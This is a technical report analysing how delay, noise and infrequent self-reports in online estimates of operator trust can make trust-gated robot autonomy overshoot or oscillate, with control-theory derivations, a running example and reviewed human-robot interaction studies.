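# Delay and noise in online trust estimates, and how they destabilise trust-gated robot autonomy

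## How a trust estimate comes to control a robot's autonomy

In trust-gated autonomy, a robot continually estimates how far its operator trusts it and sets its own level of autonomy from that estimate. It does more of the work alone when the estimate is high, and when the estimate is low it asks for confirmation, follows orders more closely or returns some control to the operator. This suits settings where one person supervises a machine that can work unaided some of the time, such as a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building or a vehicle crossing rough terrain.

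Tying a robot's autonomy to trust is appealing because people often rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See (2004), in the influential review *Trust in automation*, give cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) describes both problems in remotely driven ground robots. Distrustful operators override the robot and monitor it excessively, and overtrusting ones follow it where its perception is poor. If a wary operator is going to take over anyway, a robot that gives up some control first might reduce conflict. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot and a person clear a table together. A robot that ignores trust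 starts with the wine glass, because the glass earns the highest reward, and a partner who has little trust in the robot stops its arm. A robot that tracks trust leaves the glass until its estimate of the partner's trust has risen.

### Trust, reliance and the estimate

Trust is defined narrowly here as the operator's current willingness not to intervene while the robot acts. Lee and See instead treat trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation, while a rival tradition from organisational psychology treats it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Willingness is more useful for a gate, which has to predict whether the operator will tolerate the robot's next action. However, *Tele-Traversability* points out that an operator may trust a robot's terrain map but distrust its path planning, and a single number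 cannot show both.

Reliance describes whether the operator leaves the robot alone or takes over. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it. Workload, perceived risk and confidence in one's own driving also affect reliance. Even so, the link between trust and reliance is strong enough to be useful. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fits a model to participants' behaviour in which they are more likely to deploy the robot autonomously when their trust is high.

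A trust estimate is the robot's running guess at the operator's trust, computed from measurements. The robot has to guess because nobody can observe trust directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) calls trust a latent variable, which researchers infer from what people report, how they behave, or how their bodies respond. By contrast, *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) uses "artificial trust" to mean the machine's trust in the human, which a robot might use to decide whether to leave a task to its partner.

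### Once round the loop

Trust and autonomy form a loop even without a trust estimator. An operator who distrusts a machine uses it less, sees less of what it can do, and so has little reason to trust it more. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, gave participants robot-handling scenarios with periods of low reliability. The drops in reliability altered participants' trust, and also how often and when they switched between autonomy modes. In this loop, the operator chooses the mode. Trust-gated autonomy adds a second route from trust to autonomy, in which instruments and software estimate the operator's trust and adjust the robot's autonomy, with their own delays and errors.

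*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) describes a system in which a trust estimate controls a robot's autonomy. The process begins with the robot's behaviour. In the paper's simulated rescue game, one person and two robots search buildings after an earthquake, and only the robots can sense a gas leak that may cause an explosion. A robot therefore sometimes has good reason to refuse an order. The operator sees the refusal, perhaps without knowing the reason for it, and their trust in the robot changes.

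The system cannot observe a remote operator's posture or facial expression, so it then estimates trust from time-stamped messages, such as questions about what a robot is doing and orders to go to a building. A survey after the run would come too late to adjust the robot's autonomy during it. Surveys can also mislead, because the order of events can bias the answers and mask how trust changed during the run, as Yanco warns in *Designing Robots for Humans*. In a practice phase, the estimator learns how a particular person's messages relate to their trust, for instance whether they ask fewer status questions when trust is high. During the task, it uses new messages to update a probability distribution over trust after each observation interval, assuming that trust stays constant within the interval. The mean of that distribution can serve as the trust estimate, though Li and Zhang suggest a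 more cautious summary where safety is at stake.

The gating rule is the last step, and it turns the trust estimate into a level of autonomy. Li and Zhang measure autonomy as one minus the probability that the robot follows an instruction that contradicts its own reasoning, so a robot at 0.9 refuses nine such instructions in ten. The simplest rule they consider makes autonomy proportional to estimated trust, so the robot refuses more often when the estimate is higher. The new level changes how the robot behaves, and the operator sees the change, which completes the loop.

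Li and Zhang call this matching rule a "reactive adjustment" and warn that it may hurt the team and waste the robot's capabilities. Where trust is low, the operator may stop using the robot or micromanage it, and a robot that merely matches low trust does nothing to raise it. Their strategy keeps the matching rule for periods when trust is fairly stable. At the start of teamwork, or after a breach of trust, the robot also tries to repair trust, for example by explaining a refusal. In a study with 16 students, this strategy raised the success rate to almost 100% and cut the number of commands, compared with robots whose autonomy stayed fixed at a level set from each person's initial trust rating. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the matching rule, because their strategy differed from fixed autonomy in both adaptation and repair. Their objection also concerns the rule's effect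 on the team, not whether the rule stays stable when the trust estimate is late or noisy.

Several other projects estimate trust but do not yet use the estimate to gate autonomy. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) infers trust-related preferences from behaviour and leaves trust-driven adaptation of the robot to future work. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* likewise plans a real-time policy as future work. Good results in such studies do not show how an estimator behaves once its output changes the trust it measures.

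The form of the gate and the direction of the feedback both matter later in this report. Li and Zhang's rule uses graded gating, in which autonomy follows the estimate continuously, while on/off gating switches between two modes at a threshold. Feedback is negative if more autonomy ends up lowering trust and positive if it ends up raising trust, and both kinds occur. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people steered a remote robot along a trajectory. They trusted the robot more in the high-autonomy condition, although they had less control, and they also tracked the path more accurately. Adding a trust gate in that setting would tend to push trust and autonomy up together.

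### A running example

Suppose a remote operator supervises a mobile robot on hard ground. The operator's trust runs from 0 to 100, and the robot has two modes.

| Mode | When the robot uses it | Where trust heads on hard ground |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Trust estimate of 60 or more | 40 |
| Shared control | Trust estimate below 60 | 80 |

Under full autonomy, the operator sees the robot make errors, such as wheels slipping or a bad choice of route, and trust falls towards 40. Under shared control, the operator steers past the worst places, the robot handles the rest well, and trust rises towards 80. Trust changes with a time constant of 120 seconds, so it covers about 63% of the distance to its new value in that time. If trust is at 80 when the robot switches to full autonomy, it falls to about 55 after two minutes.

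These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The example assumes that trust falls under full autonomy on hard ground; the trajectory-tracking study just described found the opposite on an easier kind of task. There is somewhat more evidence for the time constant. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted trust models to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated formation of search robots. In the models for three clusters of participants, between 97.1% and 99.8% of the current trust value carries over to the next time step. If a step lasts one second, as the paper's other settings suggest, the time constants run from about 34 seconds to over eight minutes. So 120 seconds is plausible, but so are other values in this range. A model fitted to all participants at once gave a carry-over of 100%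 after rounding, which leaves the time constant undetermined. About a third of the participants were in a cluster that loses trust faster than it gains it, whereas the example uses the same speed in both directions.

In the example, the robot keeps switching modes on hard ground even with a perfect estimate, because full autonomy lowers trust below 60, where the rule prescribes shared control, and shared control raises it back above 60. Delay and noise affect how far trust swings and how often the mode changes.

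### Slow trust, late readings and old readings

Three different things can make a robot seem behind the times, and they have different remedies.

Trust itself may change slowly. In the example, trust that starts at 80 under full autonomy takes about 83 seconds to fall to 60. Until then, a perfect instrument would correctly show more than 60, because the operator is still willing to leave the robot alone. Engineers call this gradual response a lag. Lee and See report that a first-order equation, which has a single time constant, described how trust changed in an earlier simulated process-control experiment, and that the resulting time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. They also argue, as an inference from the feedback model, that trust which follows the automation's capability poorly "will act as a time delay" and make reliance unstable. Strictly,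 a lag differs from a pure delay because a lagging quantity starts to change immediately, while a delayed one doesn't change until the delay is over.

A reading may also arrive late. Suppose the software needs 30 seconds to process each measurement, and trust is falling through 60 under full autonomy at roughly ten points a minute. When the reading of 60 reaches the gate, trust is already below 56. The signal arrives late but otherwise unchanged, and engineers call such a pure delay dead time. Even if a new reading arrives every second, each one is still 30 seconds out of date.

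A reading that was correct and arrived promptly can still become out of date if nothing replaces it. If the robot measures trust once a minute and holds the last value in between, its error is zero just after a measurement and grows until the next. With trust falling from 60, the held value is about eight points too high by the end of the minute. The time between two successive measurements is called the sampling interval. A slider has no fixed sampling interval. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people commanding a remote robot arm could rate their trust whenever they liked, and a gate reading such a slider would have to use the last rating until the operator found time to move it. Li and Zhang's assumption that trust stays constant within an observation interval is a problem only when trust is changing.

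Measuring trust more often keeps readings from getting old but doesn't reduce dead time. Faster processing shortens dead time without changing the sampling interval. Neither makes the operator's trust change faster. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) argues for estimating trust throughout a task rather than only at its end, so that the robot can adapt immediately. This shortens the sampling interval, but the robot will still adapt late if each estimate takes a while to compute.

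### Noise, bias and drift

A reading can be perfectly timely and still wrong. Let the operator's trust stand at 63, so that full autonomy is the correct mode.

With random noise, the readings scatter around the true value: 58, then 67, then 61, then 66. Averaging them gives the true value of 63 but slows the response. With constant bias, every reading is off by the same amount. An instrument that always reads eight points too low shows 55, and averaging won't bring it closer to 63. This effectively raises the threshold, because the robot switches to full autonomy only when true trust reaches 68. An estimator can be biased because it ignores the operator's self-confidence. According to Lee and See, people with high confidence in their own skill are more inclined to take manual control when they have little trust in the system, so an estimator that infers trust from interventions alone is likely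 to underestimate a confident operator's trust.

Drift is an error that changes slowly. For example, an operator's trust may stay at 57 while other duties pile up. The operator intervenes less because they are busy, and an estimate based on intervention counts rises as if trust were growing. If it rises by one point every ten minutes, it reaches 60 after half an hour, and the robot switches to full autonomy even though the operator is overloaded and trusts it no more than before. Averaging over a few minutes cannot remove this error. Telling drift from a real, gradual change in trust requires an independent check, such as asking the operator, because the two look the same in the estimates.

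### Overshoot, limit cycles and false switches

Overshoot is a swing past the point where a correction should have stopped it. In the running example, trust falls below 60 under full autonomy, but the gate is still using an earlier reading. The robot therefore stays in full autonomy and makes more errors in front of the operator, and trust falls well below 60 before shared control begins.

A limit cycle is an oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size and period, even without noise. Trust might rise to 68, fall to 52 and rise again for as long as the hard ground lasts, with the robot changing mode each time, even though neither the terrain nor the operator's character has changed.

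A false switch is a change of mode caused by measurement noise while true trust stays on the same side of the threshold. With trust at 63, the stray reading of 58 is enough to cause one. The operator then has to share the driving, and trust starts moving towards 80 instead of 40. In a log of mode changes, a run of false switches can look much like a limit cycle. Regular timing would suggest a limit cycle, but confirming it requires a separate record of the operator's trust.

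## When delay makes the loop overshoot or cycle

Late trust estimates can make a trust-gated robot's level of autonomy oscillate persistently, but only if the feedback loop is negative, meaning that more autonomy ends up lowering trust. With graded gating, the loop must also respond strongly to changes in the estimate, and the delay must be long compared with the time trust takes to change. With on/off gating, a negative loop can cycle even if every estimate arrives without delay, and any delay then determines how far trust swings and how often the robot changes mode.

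The calculations below treat the delay as a pure dead time L and assume that trust changes with a single time constant T, which is 120 seconds in the running example.

### Which way the loop pushes

The sign of the loop depends on whether the gate grants more or less autonomy when estimated trust rises, and on whether more autonomy raises or lowers trust. On the hard ground of the running example, the gate grants full autonomy when estimated trust is high, and full autonomy then lowers trust, so the feedback is negative.

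On easy ground, the same robot drives well alone. Suppose trust moves toward 80 under full autonomy and toward 40 under shared control, where the operator has to share the driving with a robot that needs no help. An operator whose trust starts at 65 gets full autonomy and ends up at 80, while one who starts at 55 gets shared control and ends up at 40. Each mode moves trust further into the range that selects it, so the switching stops.

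In this positive loop, delay mostly postpones the moment when the robot settles in one mode, but it can also change which mode that is. Delay makes the loop cycle forever only from a few finely balanced starting points. Suppose the robot is in full autonomy when a conspicuous mistake drops the operator's trust to 55. Without delay, the robot would switch to shared control and stay there. With a 30-second delay, it switches to shared control half a minute late, returns to full autonomy for about six seconds because of readings from when trust was recovering, and then settles in shared control. With a 60-second delay, it settles in full autonomy after two short spells of shared control, because trust had climbed well above 60 before the gate reacted to the mistake.

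Loops in which the operator chooses the mode can be just as sensitive to where they start. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, model operators who switch between automatic and manual control as their trust and self-confidence change. They note that a small difference in an operator's initial inclination to trust may matter a great deal if it affects the first decision to engage the automation. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, call trust "contingent" when small disturbances change where it ends up, and argue that studies lasting hours or days may wrongly suggest that trust always converges.

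Some designs reverse the gate, so that high trust leads to less autonomy. In *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* by Wang, Shi and colleagues, one operator looks after several robots, and the aim is to keep trust within a desired range. The operator takes manual control of a robot when trust in it exceeds an upper limit, and lets it run by itself when trust drops below a lower limit. This makes the loop negative, provided that manual control lowers trust and autonomous running raises it. The design has some built-in delay, because the scheduler adjusts each robot's share of the operator's time using the highest and lowest trust over the preceding period, which is ten seconds in the paper's simulation.

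Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, also hand control to the operator when trust is high. Their robots plan their own cautious routes until the operator trusts them enough, and then the operator plans shorter, riskier paths between obstacles. They describe this as the opposite of schemes in which a loss of trust brings manual control. Such a gate would make the loop negative on easy ground, where autonomy earns trust, and positive on hard ground. A designer therefore cannot tell from the gating rule alone whether to worry about cycles.

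The sign may even differ between operators. Williams and colleagues modelled how trust responds to performance, defined as the robots' recent rate of finding survivors compared with the long-run average. In the model for their "pessimistic" cluster, about a third of participants, the coefficient on performance is negative, so better performance slightly lowers trust. That may partly be an artefact of how the paper defines performance, but it is still a reason to check the sign for each group of operators.

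### How much delay a graded gate tolerates

With graded gating on hard ground, the value that trust moves toward falls smoothly as the trust estimate rises. The loop gain K is the steepness of that fall. If K is 2, raising the estimate by one point lowers that value by two points.

Let x be the distance between current trust and the value at which the loop would rest. Then

T · dx/dt = −x(t) − K · x(t − L)

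The first term on the right describes how trust drifts back to its resting value without the gate. The second is the gate's correction, which depends on the value of trust L seconds ago. The two terms work together to shrink x when the delay is short, but with a long delay the correction may arrive after trust has already moved past its resting value, and push it further away.

To find the limit between swings that die out and swings that grow, suppose that trust swings in a steady wave with angular frequency ω. Putting such a wave into the equation gives two conditions:

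1 + K · cos(ωL) = 0

ωT = K · sin(ωL)

The first requires cos(ωL) to equal −1/K. A cosine cannot go below −1, so no wave satisfies this condition when K is below 1, and the loop is then stable at any delay. Each swing sends back a smaller one, however badly timed it is. If K is above 1, squaring and adding the two conditions gives ωT = √(K² − 1), and the longest dead time the loop tolerates is

L = T · arccos(−1/K) / √(K² − 1)

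Control engineers call this limit the delay margin. With T at 120 seconds, it is about 145 seconds for K = 2 and 56 seconds for K = 4. At the limit, trust completes a cycle every 435 seconds for K = 2 and every 195 seconds for K = 4. The margin is proportional to T, so if an operator's trust changes twice as fast, the loop can tolerate only half as much delay.

In the running example, K depends on how abruptly autonomy rises with the estimate. Trust moves toward 80 at the lowest autonomy level and toward 40 at the highest, a difference of 40 points. If autonomy rises from its lowest to its highest level over 20 points of the estimate, K = 40/20 = 2. The table gives the delay limits for several widths of this range, assuming that the value trust moves toward falls linearly as the estimate rises across it.

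| Autonomy rises over estimates of | K | Trust swings past its resting value if the delay exceeds | Swings never die out if the delay exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.4 | 64 s | no limit |
| 50 to 70 | 2 | 19 s | 145 s |
| 55 to 65 | 4 | 10 s | 56 s |
| 59 to 61 | 20 | 2 s | 10 s |

The third column comes from the same equation. Trust can return to rest without repeatedly swinging past it only if K · (L/T) · e^(L/T) is no greater than 1/e, or about 0.37. Overshoot therefore begins at much shorter delays than lasting oscillation, but it may be very small. Suppose trust has been steady at 70 when the robot reaches hard ground, K is 2 and the delay is 30 seconds. Trust falls to about 59.3 before turning back towards 60. An operator would hardly notice this overshoot of 0.7 points. With K = 4, the same delay and a start at 65, trust falls to about 57.7, overshooting the resting value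 by nearly half its initial distance above it.

The first row of the table is the proportional rule that Li and Zhang describe, applied to this example. Because the rule spreads the change in autonomy over the whole trust scale, its gain K is only 0.4, and no delay can make it cycle here. The gain would be higher if trust reacted more strongly to autonomy. If the two extremes of autonomy sent trust towards 0 and 100, the largest range the scale allows, K would be 1. A proportional rule that uses the full scale is therefore hard to destabilise with delay alone, at least when trust behaves as the equation assumes. The risk of instability comes from rules that fit most of the change in autonomy into a narrow range of trust estimates.

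When the delay exceeds the limit, the swings grow until the trust estimate leaves the range over which autonomy varies. The robot then spends part of each swing at its highest or lowest level of autonomy, and the loop settles into a limit cycle like the one an on/off gate produces.

Measuring K for trust-gated robots would show how often this matters, but the literature offers only indirect evidence. In the models of Williams and colleagues, the coefficient that links performance to trust is roughly ten times as large for the "optimistic" cluster (8% of participants) as for the "ambivalent" majority. If people's responses to autonomy vary by a similar factor, a graded gate with K = 0.4 for a typical operator could have K = 4 for an unusually responsive one, and a one-minute delay would then be too long.

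Trust-based control can make teleoperation unstable. *Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems* (Wang, 2018) considers a robot that an operator steers with a force-feedback joystick, and labels the functions of trust that scale the signals "Possible sources of instability!". The slides address this with passivity theory, which keeps a system stable by ensuring that no part of it gives out more energy than it takes in. The method copes with communication delays that vary over time. But its energy accounting covers the forces and velocities that pass between joystick and robot, so a slow swing in the operator's trust, lasting minutes, could continue while the joystick remained stable.

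### Why an on/off gate cycles at any delay

On the hard ground of the running example, trust moves toward 40 under full autonomy and toward 80 under shared control. The robot uses full autonomy when trust is above 60 and shared control when it is below, so each mode moves trust back across the threshold and the robot keeps switching, even with a perfect estimate.

Delay determines the size of the cycle. Suppose trust is rising under shared control and reaches 60. For another L seconds the gate still works with readings below 60, and trust goes on rising towards 80. When the robot finally switches, trust is above the threshold by

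M · (1 − e^(−L/T))

where M is the distance from the threshold to either resting point, 20 points in the example. Trust then falls back to 60, which takes T · ln(2 − e^(−L/T)) seconds, and a further L seconds pass before the gate reacts. Together these make half a cycle:

T · ln(2e^(L/T) − 1)

With a delay of 30 seconds, trust swings 4.4 points either side of 60 and a full cycle takes 108 seconds. Increasing the delay to 120 seconds widens the swing to 12.6 points either side and lengthens the cycle to about 358 seconds. The swing cannot exceed 20 points however long the delay, because trust never passes the resting point of the current mode.

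Cutting the delay from 120 to 30 seconds thus reduces the swing in trust to about a third, but makes the robot change mode more than three times as often. With a delay of one second, trust stays within 0.2 points of the threshold and the robot switches back and forth between modes once every four seconds. For short delays, a full cycle lasts about four times the delay, almost regardless of T. A faster estimator is therefore an improvement only if swings in trust do more harm than changes of mode.

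The same mathematics applies to other control systems. Engineers call an on/off controller a relay, and the cycle is a standard result when a relay controls a slowly responding process with dead time. *Relay feedback* (2004) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for limit cycles in first-order systems, including systems with a delay and with unequal effects in the relay's two positions. In *Low-Order Modeling from Relay Feedback*, Wang, Hang and Zou derived exact expressions for the cycle's period and size, and worked backwards from the cycle to the properties of the process. The same method would in principle work for trust. Given M = 20, a swing of 4.4 points and a period of 108 seconds imply a time constant of 120 seconds and a delay of 30 seconds. A log of mode changes supplies only the period, though, so the calculation also needs a separate record of the operator's trust.

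The cycle depends on where the threshold lies relative to the level at which trust settles. If the ground were a little easier and trust under full autonomy settled at 65, the robot would stay in full autonomy at any delay, although more autonomy would still lower trust. A threshold below 40 would also end the cycle, but it would leave the robot in full autonomy with an operator whose trust has dropped to 40. Moving the threshold to 50 keeps the cycle but makes it uneven. With a 30-second delay, the robot spends about 91 seconds in full autonomy and 39 in shared control. Many people lose trust faster than they regain it, which would make a real cycle uneven even with the threshold in the middle.

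Another common remedy, called hysteresis, is to use two thresholds, for instance switching to full autonomy above 65 and to shared control below 55. *Existing Conditions for Self-Oscillation in an Improved On-Off Control System* relates the width of the band between the thresholds to the period and size of the cycle for a first-order process with dead time. In the example, at a 30-second delay, the band nearly doubles the swing in trust, to 8.3 points, and lengthens the cycle to about three and a half minutes, so the robot changes mode half as often. The cycle stops only if the band extends beyond the two resting points, 40 and 80, and then the robot never leaves the mode it started in.

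Gao and Lee found a similar trade-off when they fitted their model to people. In the experiment behind their data, 24 participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials and could switch between automatic and manual control at any time. They tended to stay in one mode for a whole trial. The model reproduces this only if trust and self-confidence must differ by some threshold before a simulated operator switches. Without the threshold, simulated operators switch often within a trial, and with a very high one they never change their first choice. The best-fitting threshold was between these extremes. People therefore seem to have some hysteresis when they choose the mode themselves, and a gate with a single threshold removes it.

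### How fast trust changes

The results so far depend on T, which the evidence leaves uncertain by more than a factor of ten. The models of Williams and colleagues imply a range of 34 to 500 seconds. For a graded gate with K = 4, the longest tolerable dead time would be 16 seconds at the low end of that range and nearly four minutes at the high end. For the on/off gate with a 30-second delay, trust would swing by 11.7 points either way at the low end and 1.2 points at the high end, but the period would hardly differ, at 91 and 117 seconds. Two robots could therefore produce very similar logs of mode changes while their operators had very different experiences.

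The oldest measurements suggest that trust changes over minutes. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant and found that faults affected trust over several trials. Lee and Moray developed a time-series model from such experiments. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes it as a model in which current trust depends on previous trust, performance and whether the automation has failed. Gao and Lee took an inertia value of 0.5 from this earlier work, so trust in their model closes half the remaining gap to its new value at each step. If a step were one four-minute trial, T would be nearly six minutes. But simulated operators in their model can change mode several times within a trial, so its steps must be shorter, and 0.5 doesn't translate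 directly into seconds.

Ratings that come once per trial are also too coarse to show faster changes. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) criticised robot studies that measure trust only after a run for this reason, and noted that such ratings make inertia harder to detect. Their experiment examined trust in real time instead. A time constant that comes from end-of-trial ratings is evidence about slow changes in trust, but it does not show whether trust also drops within seconds of a failure.

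The study by Williams and colleagues comes closer to what a gate needs, because participants reported changes in trust during the mission, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report. Adding a second, faster component to the first-order model hardly changed its predictions for any participant, and that component died away almost completely within one step, which supports using a single T. However, participants could report only changes of five points, and their reports could be up to 45 seconds apart, so a cycle of 4.4 points either way would barely have registered.

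Their results also show a delay inside the operator. The models respond to the rate of finds over a preceding window rather than to the robots' performance at each moment. The best-fitting window was 90 seconds for two of the clusters and 120 seconds for the third. A 90-second window lags the present by 45 seconds on average. In a gated loop this would act roughly like 45 seconds of extra dead time, although averaging also weakens the response to quick swings. Faster sensors cannot remove this lag, and delays in measuring trust, such as the wait between periodic questions or the lag of a smoothing filter, add to it.

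### People are not first-order systems

A single equation with one time constant describes a person's trust only crudely. Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues argue in *Human Autonomy Teaming* that trust changes when the operator interacts with the system and finds their expectations met or disappointed, rather than continuously. In their proposed model, trust also has hysteresis, and the longer it has stayed high or low, the harder it is to shift. The model is theoretical, and the strength of these effects remains to be measured. In the earlier experiment by Desai and colleagues, a regression showed that participants tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which further complicates any model driven by performance alone.

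Most of these objections do not rule out the on/off cycle, which requires only that each mode eventually moves trust across the threshold, whether smoothly or in jumps. If trust moves in jumps, the cycle's timing becomes irregular, and whether the delay does damage depends on chance. Suppose the operator sees errors at random, about once every two minutes, and each error lowers trust. After an error takes trust below 60, a robot with a 30-second delay stays in full autonomy for another 30 seconds. In about 22% of cases the operator sees another error in that time, and in the rest the delay does no damage.

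A graded loop whose gain is below 1 also stays stable when the operator's response has further gradual stages, since these can only weaken a swing. When the gain is above 1, an extra stage can move the limit either way, because it delays the response but also weakens quick swings. With K = 2, a short extra stage lowers the limit of 145 seconds slightly, while one as slow as trust raises it to about 188 seconds. Stability at gains below 1 could fail if trust overreacts, for example if it plunges after a failure and then partly recovers by itself. The loop may then return more than a point for each point of a quick swing, even though its long-run gain is below 1. The limits of 145 and 56 seconds are therefore best treated as orders of magnitude.

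The cycle faces a more serious problem if trust recovers only when the operator can watch the robot work. Gao and Lee simulated automation that recovers from a fault. Operators returned to it sooner when its performance was always visible. When its performance was visible only during use, they tended to stay in manual control because they could not learn that the fault was gone. If shared control on hard ground similarly hid what the robot could do, trust might never climb back to 60. The robot would then stay in shared control, and the loop would stop after one switch instead of cycling as it should under the formulas.

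Trust may also become steadier with experience. Guo and Yang reanalysed data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones, and predicted each person's trust from a running tally of successes and failures. Each new event counts for less as the tally grows, so after ten times as much experience a single failure moves trust about a tenth as far. In a gated loop with a fixed delay, this would act like a lengthening T. The swings in trust would shrink over the mission, but the robot would keep changing mode, only slightly less often. But if trust hardens only after staying at one level for a long time, as Unrein and colleagues propose, it would not harden while the robot is cycling, and the swings would remain as large as they were at the start.

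## Self-reports: the interval between questions

Asking operators is the most direct way to find out how much they trust a robot, but they can answer only occasionally. Between questions, a trust-gated robot has to act on the last answer. If the questions are far enough apart, this can make the robot's autonomy oscillate, even if every answer is accurate and arrives immediately.

### How often people can answer

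Most trust questionnaires are too long to use during a task. The most widely used one is a 12-item checklist, and according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, researchers typically give it only after each block of an experiment or at the end. The same review recommends giving a 40-item scale of trust in robots only before and after an interaction. At five seconds per item, the checklist takes a minute and the longer scale more than three.

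A single question is much quicker. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator and asked them over an intercom to rate aloud their current trust in the automation, from 1 to 7. They asked eight times in a drive of about 15 minutes.

A slider stays on the screen and keeps its last position, so the operator can move it at any time. A handheld device produces a continuous signal. Lingg and Demiris (2023), in *Beyond self-report*, tested such a device, called Trusty, with 29 people who worked with an autonomous wheelchair to deliver packages to checkpoints. The researchers made the wheelchair perform well or badly, and people reported more trust when it performed well. The paper concludes that Trusty's measurements are equivalent to spoken ratings and questionnaire scores. To use the device to gate a robot's autonomy, designers would also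 need to know how quickly it follows a change in trust, which agreement with a questionnaire after the ride cannot show.

| Method | How often it is practical | Effort per answer | What the answer describes | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Before and after a task, or between blocks | A minute or more | The task or block as a whole | Memory, especially of the latest events |
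| Single question | Every minute or two | A few seconds | The present moment | Coarse scale, with no other items to average out mistakes |
| Up/same/down buttons | Several times a minute | One press | The change since the last press | Mistakes add up |
| Always-available slider | Whenever the operator chooses | One movement | The moment of the last movement | Old positions that look current |
| Handheld device | Continuously | Constant light attention | The present moment | Unknown lag between feeling and hand |

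The period an answer describes can change a study's conclusions. Ebinger and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments that disagreed about whether early or late automation failures damage trust more. One gave people a questionnaire at the end and found late failures worse, perhaps because they were fresh in people's minds. The other added up changes in trust during the task and found early failures worse. Ebinger and colleagues suspect that this second experiment stopped too soon after the late failures to record all the damage. In their own study, trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

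Desai and colleagues' criticism of end-of-run ratings also applies to driving studies. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* measured trust before and after each drive in a series and found slight declines that a single measurement per session would have missed.

The repeatability of the answers is harder to measure. People remember their first answer, which undermines the test of asking the same question twice while trust stays the same. A weaker test compares ratings of two similar statements. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, people working with an industrial robot rated "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", and the correlation between the ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. If both statements measure trust equally well and their errors are independent, between 11% and 29% of the variance in a single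 answer is noise.

Converting this to points on the 0-to-100 scale also requires knowing how much trust varies between people. Average trust among the drivers in the study by Ebinger and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.2 on the seven-point scale, or about 16 to 20 points out of 100. Together, the two studies suggest random errors of roughly 5 to 11 points in a single answer, though this is a crude estimate because they used different tasks and scales. With an on/off gate set at 60, an operator whose trust stands at 63 would answer below the threshold about a third of the time, and the robot would then stay in the wrong mode until the next question.

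More items might reduce this noise, but they don't necessarily make a measure more responsive. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people rated their trust over 40 trials with an automated aid and then completed two questionnaires. Scores on the last rating and both questionnaires were higher when the automation was more reliable. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, nevertheless advise researchers to use single questions only when they have no alternative. Single questions are probably the only option for a gate that needs an answer every minute or two.

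### Acting on the last answer

To isolate the effect of the interval, we assume that the operator answers accurately and the robot receives the answer immediately. If the robot asks every h seconds, the answer it is using is on average h/2 seconds old, or two and a half minutes if it asks every five minutes.

Take graded gating on the hard ground of the running example, and let x be the distance between trust and its resting value at the moment of an answer. The robot holds its level of autonomy until the next answer, so throughout the interval trust moves toward a value K · x on the other side of the resting value, where K is the loop gain. At the start, trust is (1 + K) · x away from that value. After h seconds, this gap has shrunk by a factor of e^(−h/T), where T is the time constant of trust, and the new distance from rest is

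x_next = −K · x + (1 + K) · x · e^(−h/T)

So from one answer to the next, the distance is multiplied by the fixed number (1 + K) · e^(−h/T) − K. This number is always below 1. If it is also above −1, the distance shrinks each time and trust settles. If it is below −1, trust lands further away on the opposite side after every answer. The loop is therefore stable only if

K < (1 + e^(−h/T)) / (1 − e^(−h/T)) = coth(h/2T)

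The hyperbolic cotangent, coth, is very large when the interval is short and falls toward 1 as the interval grows. A loop with K below 1 therefore stays stable however rarely the robot asks, just as it does with any dead time.

On/off gating needs a separate calculation. The robot can change mode only when an answer arrives. Suppose trust is d points above the threshold at one answer and d points below it at the next. It then starts M + d points from the resting point of full autonomy and ends M − d points from it, where M is again the distance from the threshold to either resting point. Since the gap shrinks by a factor of e^(−h/T),

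M − d = (M + d) · e^(−h/T), which gives d = M · tanh(h/2T)

where tanh is the reciprocal of coth. The table applies both results to the running example, with T at 120 seconds and M at 20 points.

| Question every | Graded gate: no overshoot if K is at most | Graded gate: stable if K is below | On/off gate: trust swings by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 3.5 | 8.0 | ±2.5 points |
| 60 s | 1.5 | 4.1 | ±4.9 points |
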